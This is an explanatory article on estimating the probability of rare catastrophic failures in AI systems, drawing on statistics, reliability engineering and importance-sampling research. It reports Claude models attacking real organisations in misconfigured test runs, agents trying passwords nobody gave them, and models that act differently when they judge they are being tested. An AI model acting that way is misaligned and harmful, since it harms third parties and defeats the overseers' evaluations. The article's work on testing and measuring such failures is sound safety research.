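# Detecting rare catastrophic failures of AI systems and their warning signs

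## Why can an AI system pass its tests and still fail disastrously?

A rare catastrophic failure of an AI system is an outcome that does severe, perhaps irreversible harm and is so improbable in any single use that a test of practical size will probably miss it. Researchers who study such failures borrow from statistics, reliability engineering and decision theory, which engineers applied earlier to the same problem in dams, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Most recent work is about large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, which produce text or actions in reply to a query (also called a prompt).

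Before releasing a model, a developer grades its answers to a set of test queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual size of such a set at hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use answer billions every day. This difference in scale explains much of why a model can pass its tests and still fail disastrously.

### The arithmetic of scale

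Let p be the probability that a single use ends in the failure, and n the number of uses. If the uses are independent, each one avoids the failure with probability 1 − p, and all n avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. The expected number of failures is np. For a p of one in a million:

| Uses (n) | Expected failures (np) | Chance of at least one failure |
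|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (a test) | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion (a deployment) | 1,000 | practically 100% |

A model with this flaw passes the 1,000-query test 999 times out of 1,000. Over a billion uses, it fails about 1,000 times, and the probability that it never fails has more than 400 zeros after the decimal point. The number of occasions on which the failure could have happened, n, is called the exposure. It can be counted in queries, hours or runs of an agent (a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps). An exposure of a billion is no longer large. CTV News reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, passed a billion active users in July 2026.

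The last two columns of the table nearly agree when np is small, so they are easy to confuse. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) confuse them in a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. For a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, they equate the chance of at least one harmful output in a day with the expected number, which is 1. The actual chance is 63%. The model would produce no harmful output on more than a third of days, and an observer who looked on one of those days might conclude that it was safe.

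The expected number of failures is np even if the uses aren't independent, because expected values add either way. The formula for the chance of at least one failure does assume independence, and real failures tend to cluster, for instance when a troublesome prompt spreads among users or an update changes every copy of a model at once. Clustering doesn't change the average number of failures, but it concentrates them in fewer, larger bursts with longer periods without failures between them.

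A difference in p too small to show up in a test can mean many more failures after release. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies measured failure probabilities by expected query volume and finds that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures. In the example above, a second model that fails once in 10,000 uses would still pass the 1,000-query test nine times out of ten, but would then fail 100,000 times in a billion uses.

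This arithmetic requires a fixed definition of failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a stricter grader that also flags borderline answers produces a larger p for the same model.

The value of p depends just as much on who is asking. The deployment distribution is the mix of inputs and situations that a system meets in real use, and p is an average over that mix. Test sets usually come from somewhere else. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the usual test as a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs, because testers choose queries that seem likely to cause trouble. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a word-based scale of similarity the test prompts scored 0.18 against each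 other and 0.057 against the real queries. (The real queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison leaves open how closely the test sets resemble the traffic of actual attackers.)

A clean test bounds p only for the distribution its queries were drawn from. In an extreme case that Kaur constructs, all the harmful inputs lie in a region that testers almost never sample and users almost always do, so a test of any length comes out clean and the deployed system fails nearly every time. The table assumes that test queries and user queries come from the same distribution. Even then, a test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly miss the one-in-a-million flaw.

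### Three sources of rarity

A failure rate of one in a million can arise in different ways. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same query can get a different answer each time. A query's elicitation probability, a term from Jones and colleagues, is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If every query gets one answer, the overall p is the average elicitation probability across the deployment distribution.

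Suppose two models both have a failure probability p of one in a million. Model A always fails on one query in a million and never on the others. Model B can fail on any query, once in a million answers. Testers who take one answer to each of 1,000 queries have a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure from either model, so they cannot tell the two apart. If they instead take 1,000 answers to each query, a million in all, their chance of seeing a failure rises to 63% for model B but stays at 0.1% for model A, because model A never fails on a harmless query, however often they repeat it.

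Model A fails on a rare input. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study this case using models that always output the most probable next word, so the only randomness is in which query is drawn. They try to estimate probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9, a range where plain sampling would require too many samples to be feasible. A tester therefore has to seek out unusual inputs deliberately and then work out how often they would have occurred naturally.

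Model B's failure is a rare sampled answer, which a tester can look for by repeating the same query. Angell and colleagues gave five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, 313 plainly worded harmful requests that used no tricks to get around the models' training. When each model gave only its single most probable answer, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests and Olmo-3-7B to 0.3%. After 10,000 sampled answers per request, the shares with at least one harmful answer were 74.0% and 17.9%. These shares depend heavily on the accuracy of the automatic grading. A grader that wrongly flagged, on average, one in 10,000 harmless answers would produce an apparent failure on about 63% of the requests through its errors alone. There is little doubt that repeated sampling reveals more failures, since the graders found harmful answers to many requests well before the 10,000th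 sample, but the exact shares are less certain.

These two sources mix in real systems. Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times without attempting an attack. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording. Most of the risk can therefore come from the tail, the extreme end of a distribution where the rarest or worst outcomes lie. Here, the tail is the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

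A failure can also be rare because the circumstance that triggers it is rare. The input may be ordinary and the model's response predictable, but something around the system is wrong, such as a permission set too wide, a safeguard switched off, or a sandbox (an isolated computer environment for testing) that is not fully sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how a misconfiguration left test machines connected to the internet, and the company's Claude models attacked real organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. The behaviour was common once the circumstance arose. When Anthropic later recreated elements of the situation, the model Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

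When a failure depends on a rare circumstance, its probability is the probability of the circumstance multiplied by the probability of failure given the circumstance. Suppose a sandbox is misconfigured in one run out of 10,000 and the model does harm in 80% of such runs. The overall rate is 8 in 100,000, yet a million runs in a correctly configured sandbox would show none of these failures. A few dozen runs in a deliberately misconfigured copy would be enough to estimate the 80% fairly well. The 1 in 10,000 has to be estimated from other evidence, such as records of how often engineers make that mistake. It is harder still to think of the circumstance in the first place. For example, Anthropic had never tested an exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

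### What red-teaming measures

Developers have long searched for rare failures by red-teaming, in which a group of evaluators looks for inputs that make a system misbehave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this has an advantage over fixed tests because evaluators can adapt to the particular system and design inputs to bring out its worst behaviour. Red-teaming is good at finding failures that random sampling would never reach, but because evaluators choose inputs to cause failures, the results don't show how often those failures would occur in ordinary use.

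A red team might work for a week and find a prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a toxic gas. This doesn't show whether users would type something equivalent a thousand times a day or once in a decade, because the team picked the prompt because it worked, without tracking how probable such a prompt is in real use. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that red-teaming shows where and how a model fails, but not how probable the failure is. That probability is defined only for a stated distribution of prompts, and a red team doesn't sample its prompts from that distribution.

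Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe red-teaming of this sort as an "existence proof" because one reproducible example shows that the failure is possible. They accept that use but object to the attack success rate, a percentage that many red-teaming studies report and that readers easily mistake for a failure rate. In one published comparison, an attack method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The first counted as successful if any of 392 sampled answers was harmful, while the rival had one answer per request. By the same formula as before, 1 − (1 − p)^n, a request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% probability of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The attack success rate therefore depends on the number of tries as well as the weakness of the model.

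The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team finding nothing does not imply that the risks are low, since bugs often escape detection, particularly when the team has little access or time. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats a red team as a process that produces inputs and has some probability of success, which may be tiny without being zero. A team that finds nothing has run this process a limited number of times, and that number is easy to overstate. By Kaur's accounting, an expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each in light of the last, has run one trial rather than a hundred. Meanwhile, users of a released model run their own searches for as long as they like.

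Red-teaming and ordinary tests also rely on a model behaving the same way under test as it would in use. Williams and colleagues note that models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated, which is called evaluation awareness, and act differently. The Alignment Research Center considers the worst case, a system that pretends to be harmless until it judges that it is no longer under test. Such a system would pass nearly every test, but it would presumably sometimes mistake a test for real use, so it would have a small probability of behaving catastrophically even on test inputs. A method that could detect that small probability could distinguish the system from a harmless one, whereas a search for actual failures would find none in either.

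### Estimating and watching

A failure that is rare per query but certain to occur across a deployment can be measured after release. If a model gives dangerous chemical instructions once in a million answers, a billion answers contain about 1,000 cases. The developer can count these cases, compare the count with a forecast made before release, and correct the model, though some harm will already have occurred.

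A disaster that may happen once or never leaves no record of repeated failures from which to estimate its probability. The Alignment Research Center calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world, such as an engineering assistant proposing a device capable of large-scale harm. Nobody can wait for such failures to accumulate before estimating the risk. Ten years without a disaster would be 90% likely if the yearly chance were one in 100, and 99.9% likely if it were one in 10,000, so a clean history barely helps distinguish a serious risk from one a hundred times smaller.

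Dangerous answers and disasters are often stages in the same chain of events. Suppose one answer in a million is dangerous, and one dangerous answer in a million reaches someone able and willing to cause mass harm. A billion uses would then produce about 1,000 dangerous answers, enough to count, but the expected number of disasters would be only 0.001, too low for counting to work.

The first of two tasks is to estimate the probability of the failure, preferably before release. This requires a definition of the failure, the distribution of inputs expected in deployment, the number of inputs the system will handle, and a way to learn about rare failures without waiting for them to occur by chance. The estimate can miss failures caused by inputs that the assumed distribution leaves out. Williams and colleagues, who rehearse a release by running the new model on past conversations, observe that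 a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a rehearsal of one million (the chance is about 10%). They add that if the new model has abilities its predecessor lacked, past conversations may never require them, and even better sampling from those conversations would then not be enough.

The other task is to watch the system in operation for precursors. A precursor is an observable event or condition that comes before a disaster and raises its probability. An agent trying a password nobody gave it and failing to get in might be one. Precursors can be far more common than the disaster, and common enough to count. They can also reveal circumstances that no tester imagined. But they are ambiguous, because most are not followed by a disaster. An event that precedes harmless outcomes as often as harmful ones is not a precursor.

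Observers can count precursors over time and use them as an indicator, a quantity they expect to change before a disaster happens. They need to divide the count by exposure, such as the number of agent runs. If stray password attempts rise from 20 in one month to 40 in the next while the number of agent runs triples, the rate per run has fallen by a third.

The value of a warning depends on its lead time, the interval between when someone could detect it and when the harm occurs. For AI agents, this interval can be short. According to Anthropic, the test runs in which Claude models attacked real organisations lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each. A monthly review of the logs would have revealed the warning and the damage at the same time.

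## What does a long run without failures prove?

A model that fails once in a million uses would almost certainly complete 1,000 trials without a failure, and dividing failures by trials would then wrongly put its failure probability at zero. Statisticians therefore ask how large the failure probability p could be before a test with no failures became implausible.

### The rule of three

The probability of a clean test of N independent trials, (1 − p)^N, shrinks as p grows. By convention, the limit of plausibility is the p at which it has fallen to 5%:

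(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/N

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, and each test has the same probability p of failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on p at about 3/n. With any larger p, the tests would have shown at least one failure more than 95% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have data on more than 30 patients.

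After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean three million failures in a billion uses. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester needs three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

The 95% describes how the test performs over many uses, not the probability that p lies below a particular bound. Suppose a developer runs 300 trials on each of 100 model versions that each fail 1% of the time. About five versions will pass by luck, and for each of them the rule gives a bound just under 1%, which is too low. If the developer releases one of those five and reports only its clean test, readers will see only the wrong bound. The bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate of p because it is pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*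 notes that this pessimism compounds when someone combines several such figures.

### Starting from a prior belief

Bayesian statistics gives a probability that p is below some value, but it requires a prior, a distribution describing what the assessor believed about p before the test. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1). Multiplying this density by (1 − p)^N, the probability of a test of N uses without a failure, gives the updated belief, Beta(a, b + N). Its mean is a/(a + b + N), which is also the probability that the next use fails.

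The numbers a and b work like counts of imaginary earlier failures and successes. Clean trials add only to b, so a remains whatever the assessor chose. Once N is much larger than a + b, the mean is close to a/N, and doubling a doubles the estimate however long the clean run has lasted. For 1,000 clean trials:

| Prior | Mean p after the test | 95% upper bound on p | Expected failures in a billion uses |
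|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1 in 1,002 | 0.30% | 998,000 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1 in 2,002 | 0.19% | 500,000 |
| Optimistic, Beta(1, 999,999) | 1 in 1,001,000 | 0.0003% | 999 |

The uniform prior treats every value of the failure probability p as equally likely, and the Jeffreys prior is another standard prior that assumes little. After a long run without failures, the estimates of p from these two priors differ by a factor of two. The optimistic assessor expected one failure in a million before the test and expects almost exactly the same rate afterwards.

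*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues from such conflicts that assessors should put what they know into the prior, since "it is better to be candid than conservative". That works well for a surgical complication with a long medical literature, but an assessor may have little knowledge to put into a prior for a new kind of AI failure.

### Ultra-reliable software

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how much a failure-free test could help show that a system meets this requirement.

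They assumed a constant but unknown failure rate λ, so that a program survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). As a prior for λ they used a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, a and b, much like the beta. After t₀ hours without a failure, averaging over the updated belief gives the probability of surviving another t hours:

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

An assessor who claims complete ignorance can set a = 1 and b = 0, which reduces the formula to t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Before giving the program even odds of surviving another billion hours, the assessor would need to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, about 114,000 years. These odds depend on the prior, and setting a = 0.5 instead raises the even chance to 71%. Counting uses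 instead of hours gives almost the same result. Under a uniform prior, a model that has passed 1,000 trials has an even chance of passing 1,000 more and about a one-in-a-million chance of passing a billion more.

A developer's past successes are only limited evidence that its next project will meet the target. If n earlier projects all met it, and the assessor again starts from ignorance, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance of missing the target is still about 8%, even if the new project closely resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure such resemblance in software.

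Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA. If a system fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, the expected wait for a failure is 10^10 hours. That means over a million years of testing on one machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines. They also considered fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

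AI developers have the advantage that they can run many copies of a language model at once, whereas Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant flight computer. A million copies of a model would accumulate 10^10 hours in about 14 months. A large company could feasibly test three million short answers, but it would find it much harder to arrange three million ten-hour agent runs with someone or something checking every step.

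Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND (*Driving to Safety*, 2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a similar death rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths expected.

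Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271 million miles by September 2026, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). This is close to the RAND figure, but that figure applies only to an unchanged car with no fatal crashes. The same distance is far more informative about injuries, because they are common enough to count. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) relays the company's figure of 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Combined with the 82% reduction, this implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026.

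Regulators have mostly avoided relying on reliability claims that testing cannot prove. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate mechanisms. Guidance for airliner software set no numerical target for software errors and relied on good practice instead.

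### Adding other evidence

Assessors usually have evidence besides the test result, such as an inspection of a separate safety mechanism or records from similar systems. This evidence seldom justifies one exact prior, but it may justify a rougher statement, such as 90% confidence that p is below one in 100 million. Conservative Bayesian inference starts from only that rough statement and uses whichever prior consistent with it gives the least favourable result.

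Let θ be the prior confidence that p is no higher than a target ε, and let b now stand for the looser bound that the assessor wants to establish. After a clean run, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b. The good system is then as bad as the assessor's belief allows, and the bad system is only slightly too dangerous, which makes it as hard as possible to expose. The resulting confidence that p is below b is

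θ(1 − ε)^N / [θ(1 − ε)^N + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^N]

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to the RAND problem. An assessor who is already 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million fatality-free miles, rather than 275 million, to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as they are. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million. (The RAND figure uses the other meaning of 95%, so the comparison is only rough.)

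For an AI model, suppose the assessor is 90% confident that p is below one in 100 million and wants 95% confidence that it is below one in a million. The formula requires about 755,000 clean trials instead of three million. After 1,000 clean trials, the confidence has risen only from 90% to 90.01%, so a developer who reported "90% confidence, supported by testing" would be reporting the prior. Conservative inference shows how little the testing added, and it saves trials when the prior confidence is justified, but the argument for that confidence may be wrong. It also cannot support a bound tighter than ε, here one in 100 million, however long the clean run.

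A fully specified prior can build in confidence that the assessor has no evidence for. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated how many demands a program must handle without failure before an assessor can be 99% confident that it will also handle the next 46. Under a uniform prior, the answer is 4,602. When they kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of p, and assumed the worst within each range, the answer rose to 46,861. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how the uniform prior spreads probability within those ranges, which an assessor might have no evidence for.

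Prior confidence can also support a gradual release. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes an aircraft type that may eventually make hundreds of millions of flights but has made only about 1,000 before certification. Regulators need enough confidence for the first six months with a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they support confidence in the next period with a larger fleet. Under the ignorance prior, going from 1,000 uses to a billion takes about 20 doublings, each with an even chance of a failure, so at least one failure is very likely. The argument is much stronger if the assessor has good reason to believe that the software contains no faults, because a 90% probability of having none guarantees at least a 90% chance that any future run will be free of failures. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using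 Possibly Correlated Tests*, rule out assuming this for self-driving cars, which depend on imperfect machine learning. The assumption doesn't suit language models either. A failure may also happen at some stage of a gradual release, so the approach is reasonable only if that failure is survivable.

### Shared flaws

The bound requires independent trials, meaning that once p is known, the outcome of one trial does not help predict the next. Trials on copies of one AI model can meet this requirement even though the copies share all the same flaws. If each copy receives its own query, drawn at random from the deployment distribution, every trial has the same p and the rule of three holds.

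It fails when trials share a circumstance. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI agents, derives its test cases from 76 source tasks. To calculate margins of error, it resamples whole tasks, so that related cases stay together. If an agent passed every case in such a benchmark, and its failures depended entirely on the task, the N in the rule would be 76 and the bound 3.9%, however many thousands of runs the testers had made. (Resampling would not reveal this, because every resample of a clean record is also clean.)

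Shared flaws do more damage when one copy serves as a safeguard for another. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote on each output, so the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. If each program fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, the system fails about three times in a trillion. If the three are identical and fail on the same inputs, the system fails once in a million runs, over 300,000 times as often. Having separate teams write the programs helps less than expected. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli discuss, 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than independence would predict.

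Testing can expose a strong dependence like that one, but it cannot confirm independence at the level that matters. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. A tester who then assumed independence would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of more than 300.

If test results may not be independent, a long run without failures can eventually lower confidence in a program. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who starts out 75% confident that a program fails at most once in 100,000 demands, but who has some suspicion that successes tend to follow successes. As tests without failures accumulate, the assessor's confidence that the failure probability is below one in 10,000 first rises and then falls. Even a good program with a small failure probability should eventually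 fail, so if a program almost never fails in a million tests, the tests may be easy or failures may be going unnoticed. These explanations become more probable as the run without failures continues.

### Changed uses and changed systems

A run without failures bounds the failure probability p only for the system tested and the kinds of inputs used in the test. Suppose one in 1,000 uses after release is of a kind missing from the test. Out of a billion uses, that is a million, and all of them could fail without contradicting the test result, however long the test lasted.

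When the new conditions resemble the old, some of the evidence carries over. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) models a car that has driven in winter and will now drive in summer. In its example, even with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones under conservative inference.

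Updating the system weakens the evidence in the same way. In the example by Zhao and colleagues, the old version of the car has completed 69 million miles without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. With 99% confidence, it needs another 19 million miles, and with 80% confidence, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's because the assessor had a strong belief about the old version's safety but has only a comparison for the new one. Developers who retrain a language model every few months would face this calculation each time, and would have to justify being 99% confident that the new version is no worse.

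A common mistake is to restart the count after fixing a failure, as if the failure had never happened. Salako and Muhammad follow an older, more cautious rule that still counts the failure and gives no credit for the fix. Under the uniform prior, one failure raises the requirement from 4,602 demands to 9,229 in total. Fixes can introduce new faults, and a model trained on the query it failed may pass that query without becoming safer on others.

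### An imperfect judge

Someone or something has to decide whether each output was a failure. In large tests, this judge is usually another AI model. Its sensitivity, r, is the share of true failures that it flags. If it never raises a false alarm, each trial produces a flagged failure with probability rp, and a run without flags has probability (1 − rp)^N. Setting this to 0.05 and solving as before gives

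p ≈ 3/(rN)

| Sensitivity (r) | Bound on p after 1,000 trials without a flag | Trials without a flag needed to show one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 50% | 0.6% | 6 million |
| 10% | 3% | 30 million |
| 1% | 30% | 300 million |

The judge also needs testing, and the rule of three applies to that test too. A judge that catches 20 known failures out of 20 could still be missing up to 14% of such failures, which would loosen the bound on p by about a sixth, a tolerable amount. A larger risk is that the 20 examples are failures somebody has already noticed. In the formula, r is the judge's sensitivity to the rare failure in question, which may be subtler than any of the examples. If the judge never recognises that failure, r is zero and no number of trials gives a bound. This is more likely when the judge is a copy of the tested model, because a misunderstanding that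 produces a harmful answer may also make the answer look harmless.

Even a careful human judge can lack the necessary information. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine a monitor that can override a self-driving car. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, that does not show braking was necessary, so an assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. In their example, the monitor makes four errors in 50,000 decisions: two needless interventions and two missed dangers. From a log that recorded only "four errors", an assessor could not tell whether all four were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that even deliberately cautious use of such coarse records can make a system look safer than the evidence warrants.

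## How can a failure too rare to observe be given a probability?

Three million trials without a failure can bound the failure probability at one in a million, but they can't show whether the true probability is just below that bound or a thousand times smaller. Importance sampling can sometimes estimate such a probability from about a thousand trials. The tester samples from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are common, and then weights the results to correct for the difference. Pollsters do something similar when they interview ten times as many members of a small minority as a random sample would include and count each of their answers as a tenth.

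### Importance sampling

Let P(x) be the probability that a model produces the output x, and Q(x) the probability that the proposal produces it. Let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The failure probability p is the total probability of all failing outputs, and multiplying and dividing by Q(x) leaves it unchanged:

p = Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x)

The sum on the right is an average over outputs drawn from the proposal. A tester can therefore estimate it by drawing N outputs from the proposal, adding P(x)/Q(x) for each failure, and dividing the total by N.

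Suppose an AI agent destroys a user's data in one run out of a million, and an altered copy of the agent does so in one run out of ten. If the alteration made every such run 100,000 times more probable, each failure has a weight of 10^-5. In 1,000 runs of the copy, the tester would see about 100 failures and estimate the original agent's failure probability as 100 × 10^-5 / 1,000, or 10^-6, the correct value. The number of failures has a standard deviation of about 9.5, so the typical error is nearly 10%. To reach the same accuracy with the original agent, the tester would need about 110 million runs.

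In practice the weights are rarely equal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that shows how much this matters. If r is the share of the proposal's outputs that are failures, then

squared relative error = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

where D is the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their mean. D is zero if the proposal amplifies every way of failing by the same factor. With r = 0.1, D = 0 and N = 1,000, the formula gives the error of nearly 10% found above.

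Now suppose the original agent destroys data equally often by deleting files and by overwriting them, but the altered copy deletes 99 times as often as it overwrites. D is then about 24, and the error rises to 50%. In 1,000 runs the tester would expect 99 deletions and one overwrite, and that overwrite would add as much to the estimate as all the deletions together. The tester has a 37% chance of seeing no overwrites, in which case the estimate would be about half the true value.

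An ideal proposal distribution would produce only failures, in the same relative proportions as the original model produces them. A single sample would then give the exact failure probability, p. But building this distribution requires knowing p, so practical methods can only approximate it.

### Failures that the proposal misses

Suppose instead that overwriting accounts for 90% of the failures, and the altered copy never overwrites. The tester would still see about 100 failures in 1,000 runs, all of them deletions with equal weights of 10^-6. The estimate would be 10^-7, which is ten times too low, with an apparent error of 10%. The tester could not detect the mistake from the data, and more samples would shrink the apparent error without correcting the estimate. Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage.

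Testers can check the weights, but only for outputs that the proposal has produced. One common check is the effective sample size, which falls when a few large weights dominate the total. Here the failures all have equal weights, so their effective sample size would be the maximum possible. The weights of all outputs, including harmless ones, should also average 1, but the missing failures would lower that average by less than one part in a million.

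Importance sampling is unbiased as long as the proposal has some chance of producing every failure. Its estimates are then correct on average over endless repetitions, but almost every individual estimate can still be too low. If the copy overwrites files once in a billion runs, then 999,999 out of a million tests would contain no overwrite and give a failure probability near 10^-7. The remaining test would give an absurd estimate of about 90%, which would bring the average up to the correct value.

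By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate that is never negative can be ten or more times too high at most one time in ten, but no similar rule limits how often it is ten times too low. A high estimate is therefore fairly good evidence that a model is dangerous, especially since the tester can inspect the failures behind it, while a low estimate is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. To bound the probability of failures that a proposal might miss, the tester has to sample from the original model and apply the rule of three.

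### Rare answers to a fixed query

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probabilities of individual queries. Their proposal, used only for measurement, was an altered copy of each model that was more prone to harmful answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A tester with access to a model's parameters, the numbers that define it, can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in an answer to get P(x) and Q(x) for the whole answer.

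Multiplying across tokens means that small differences between the two models can produce very uneven weights for long answers. If the copy makes each token 5% more probable than the original does, a 200-token answer becomes about 17,000 times more probable. A stronger alteration yields more failures but makes the weights more uneven, so Angell and colleagues searched for a good compromise on a tenth of the queries and then used that setting for all of them.

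Compared with plain sampling of 10,000 answers per query, importance sampling generally gave similar estimates from 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for two other kinds of misbehaviour, flattering the user and inventing facts, and it reduced the number of samples most where the behaviour was rarest. This greatly reduces the computation needed for repeated sampling, which can change which model appears safer. At small numbers of samples, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B did, but beyond about 1,000 samples per request it answered more.

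Angell and colleagues also checked their highest estimates with fresh samples. This was useful because picking the highest of many estimates favours those that are too high by luck. For each of 100 requests, they took the rewording with the highest estimated probability of a harmful answer and sampled 100 answers to it. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 61% of these rewordings, compared with 11% of the original requests, so the high estimates reflected real weaknesses.

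Low estimates are harder to check. If the true probability is 10^-4, then 10,000 plain samples contain one harmful answer on average, and Angell and colleagues excluded from the comparison any query for which plain sampling found none. Some of their estimates are far lower, such as 5 × 10^-12 for the probability that Phi-4 gives a harmful answer to a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. Plain sampling could not confirm that figure, and it can be right only if the automatic grader wrongly flags fewer than one in 200 billion answers, because the estimate counts every flagged answer as a failure. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same request was exactly zero, although the estimate for one rewording was 14%.

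### Checking estimates down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested whether importance sampling could work for much rarer events. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains the altered copy in many small steps. Each step makes the event more common, while a penalty limits how far the copy departs from the original model. The penalty grows if the weights become too uneven.

Angell and colleagues build their proposal from examples of the unwanted behaviour, which are hard to get when the behaviour is very rare. Iterative Unalignment instead uses a training signal, a score that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then issuing a destructive delete command, the signal could be the delete command alone. This signal would also favour attempts that fail for lack of permission, which would waste some samples but do little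 other harm. A signal that missed some ways of causing the event would be worse, because it would lead to under-coverage that the penalty could not repair.

To check their estimates, Yang and colleagues needed events with known probabilities. Measuring a one-in-a-billion event to within 10% by plain sampling would take about 100 billion runs, so they mostly used a simpler kind of event, the appearance of a particular token in a text that begins "Once upon a time". At each position in an ordinary run, the model outputs the probability that the token comes next. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears, then averaging the totals over many runs, gives the event's probability, even if the token never appears. For example, the word "Sorceress" has about a 6 in 100,000 chance of appearing in the next 50 tokens from GPT-2 Small.

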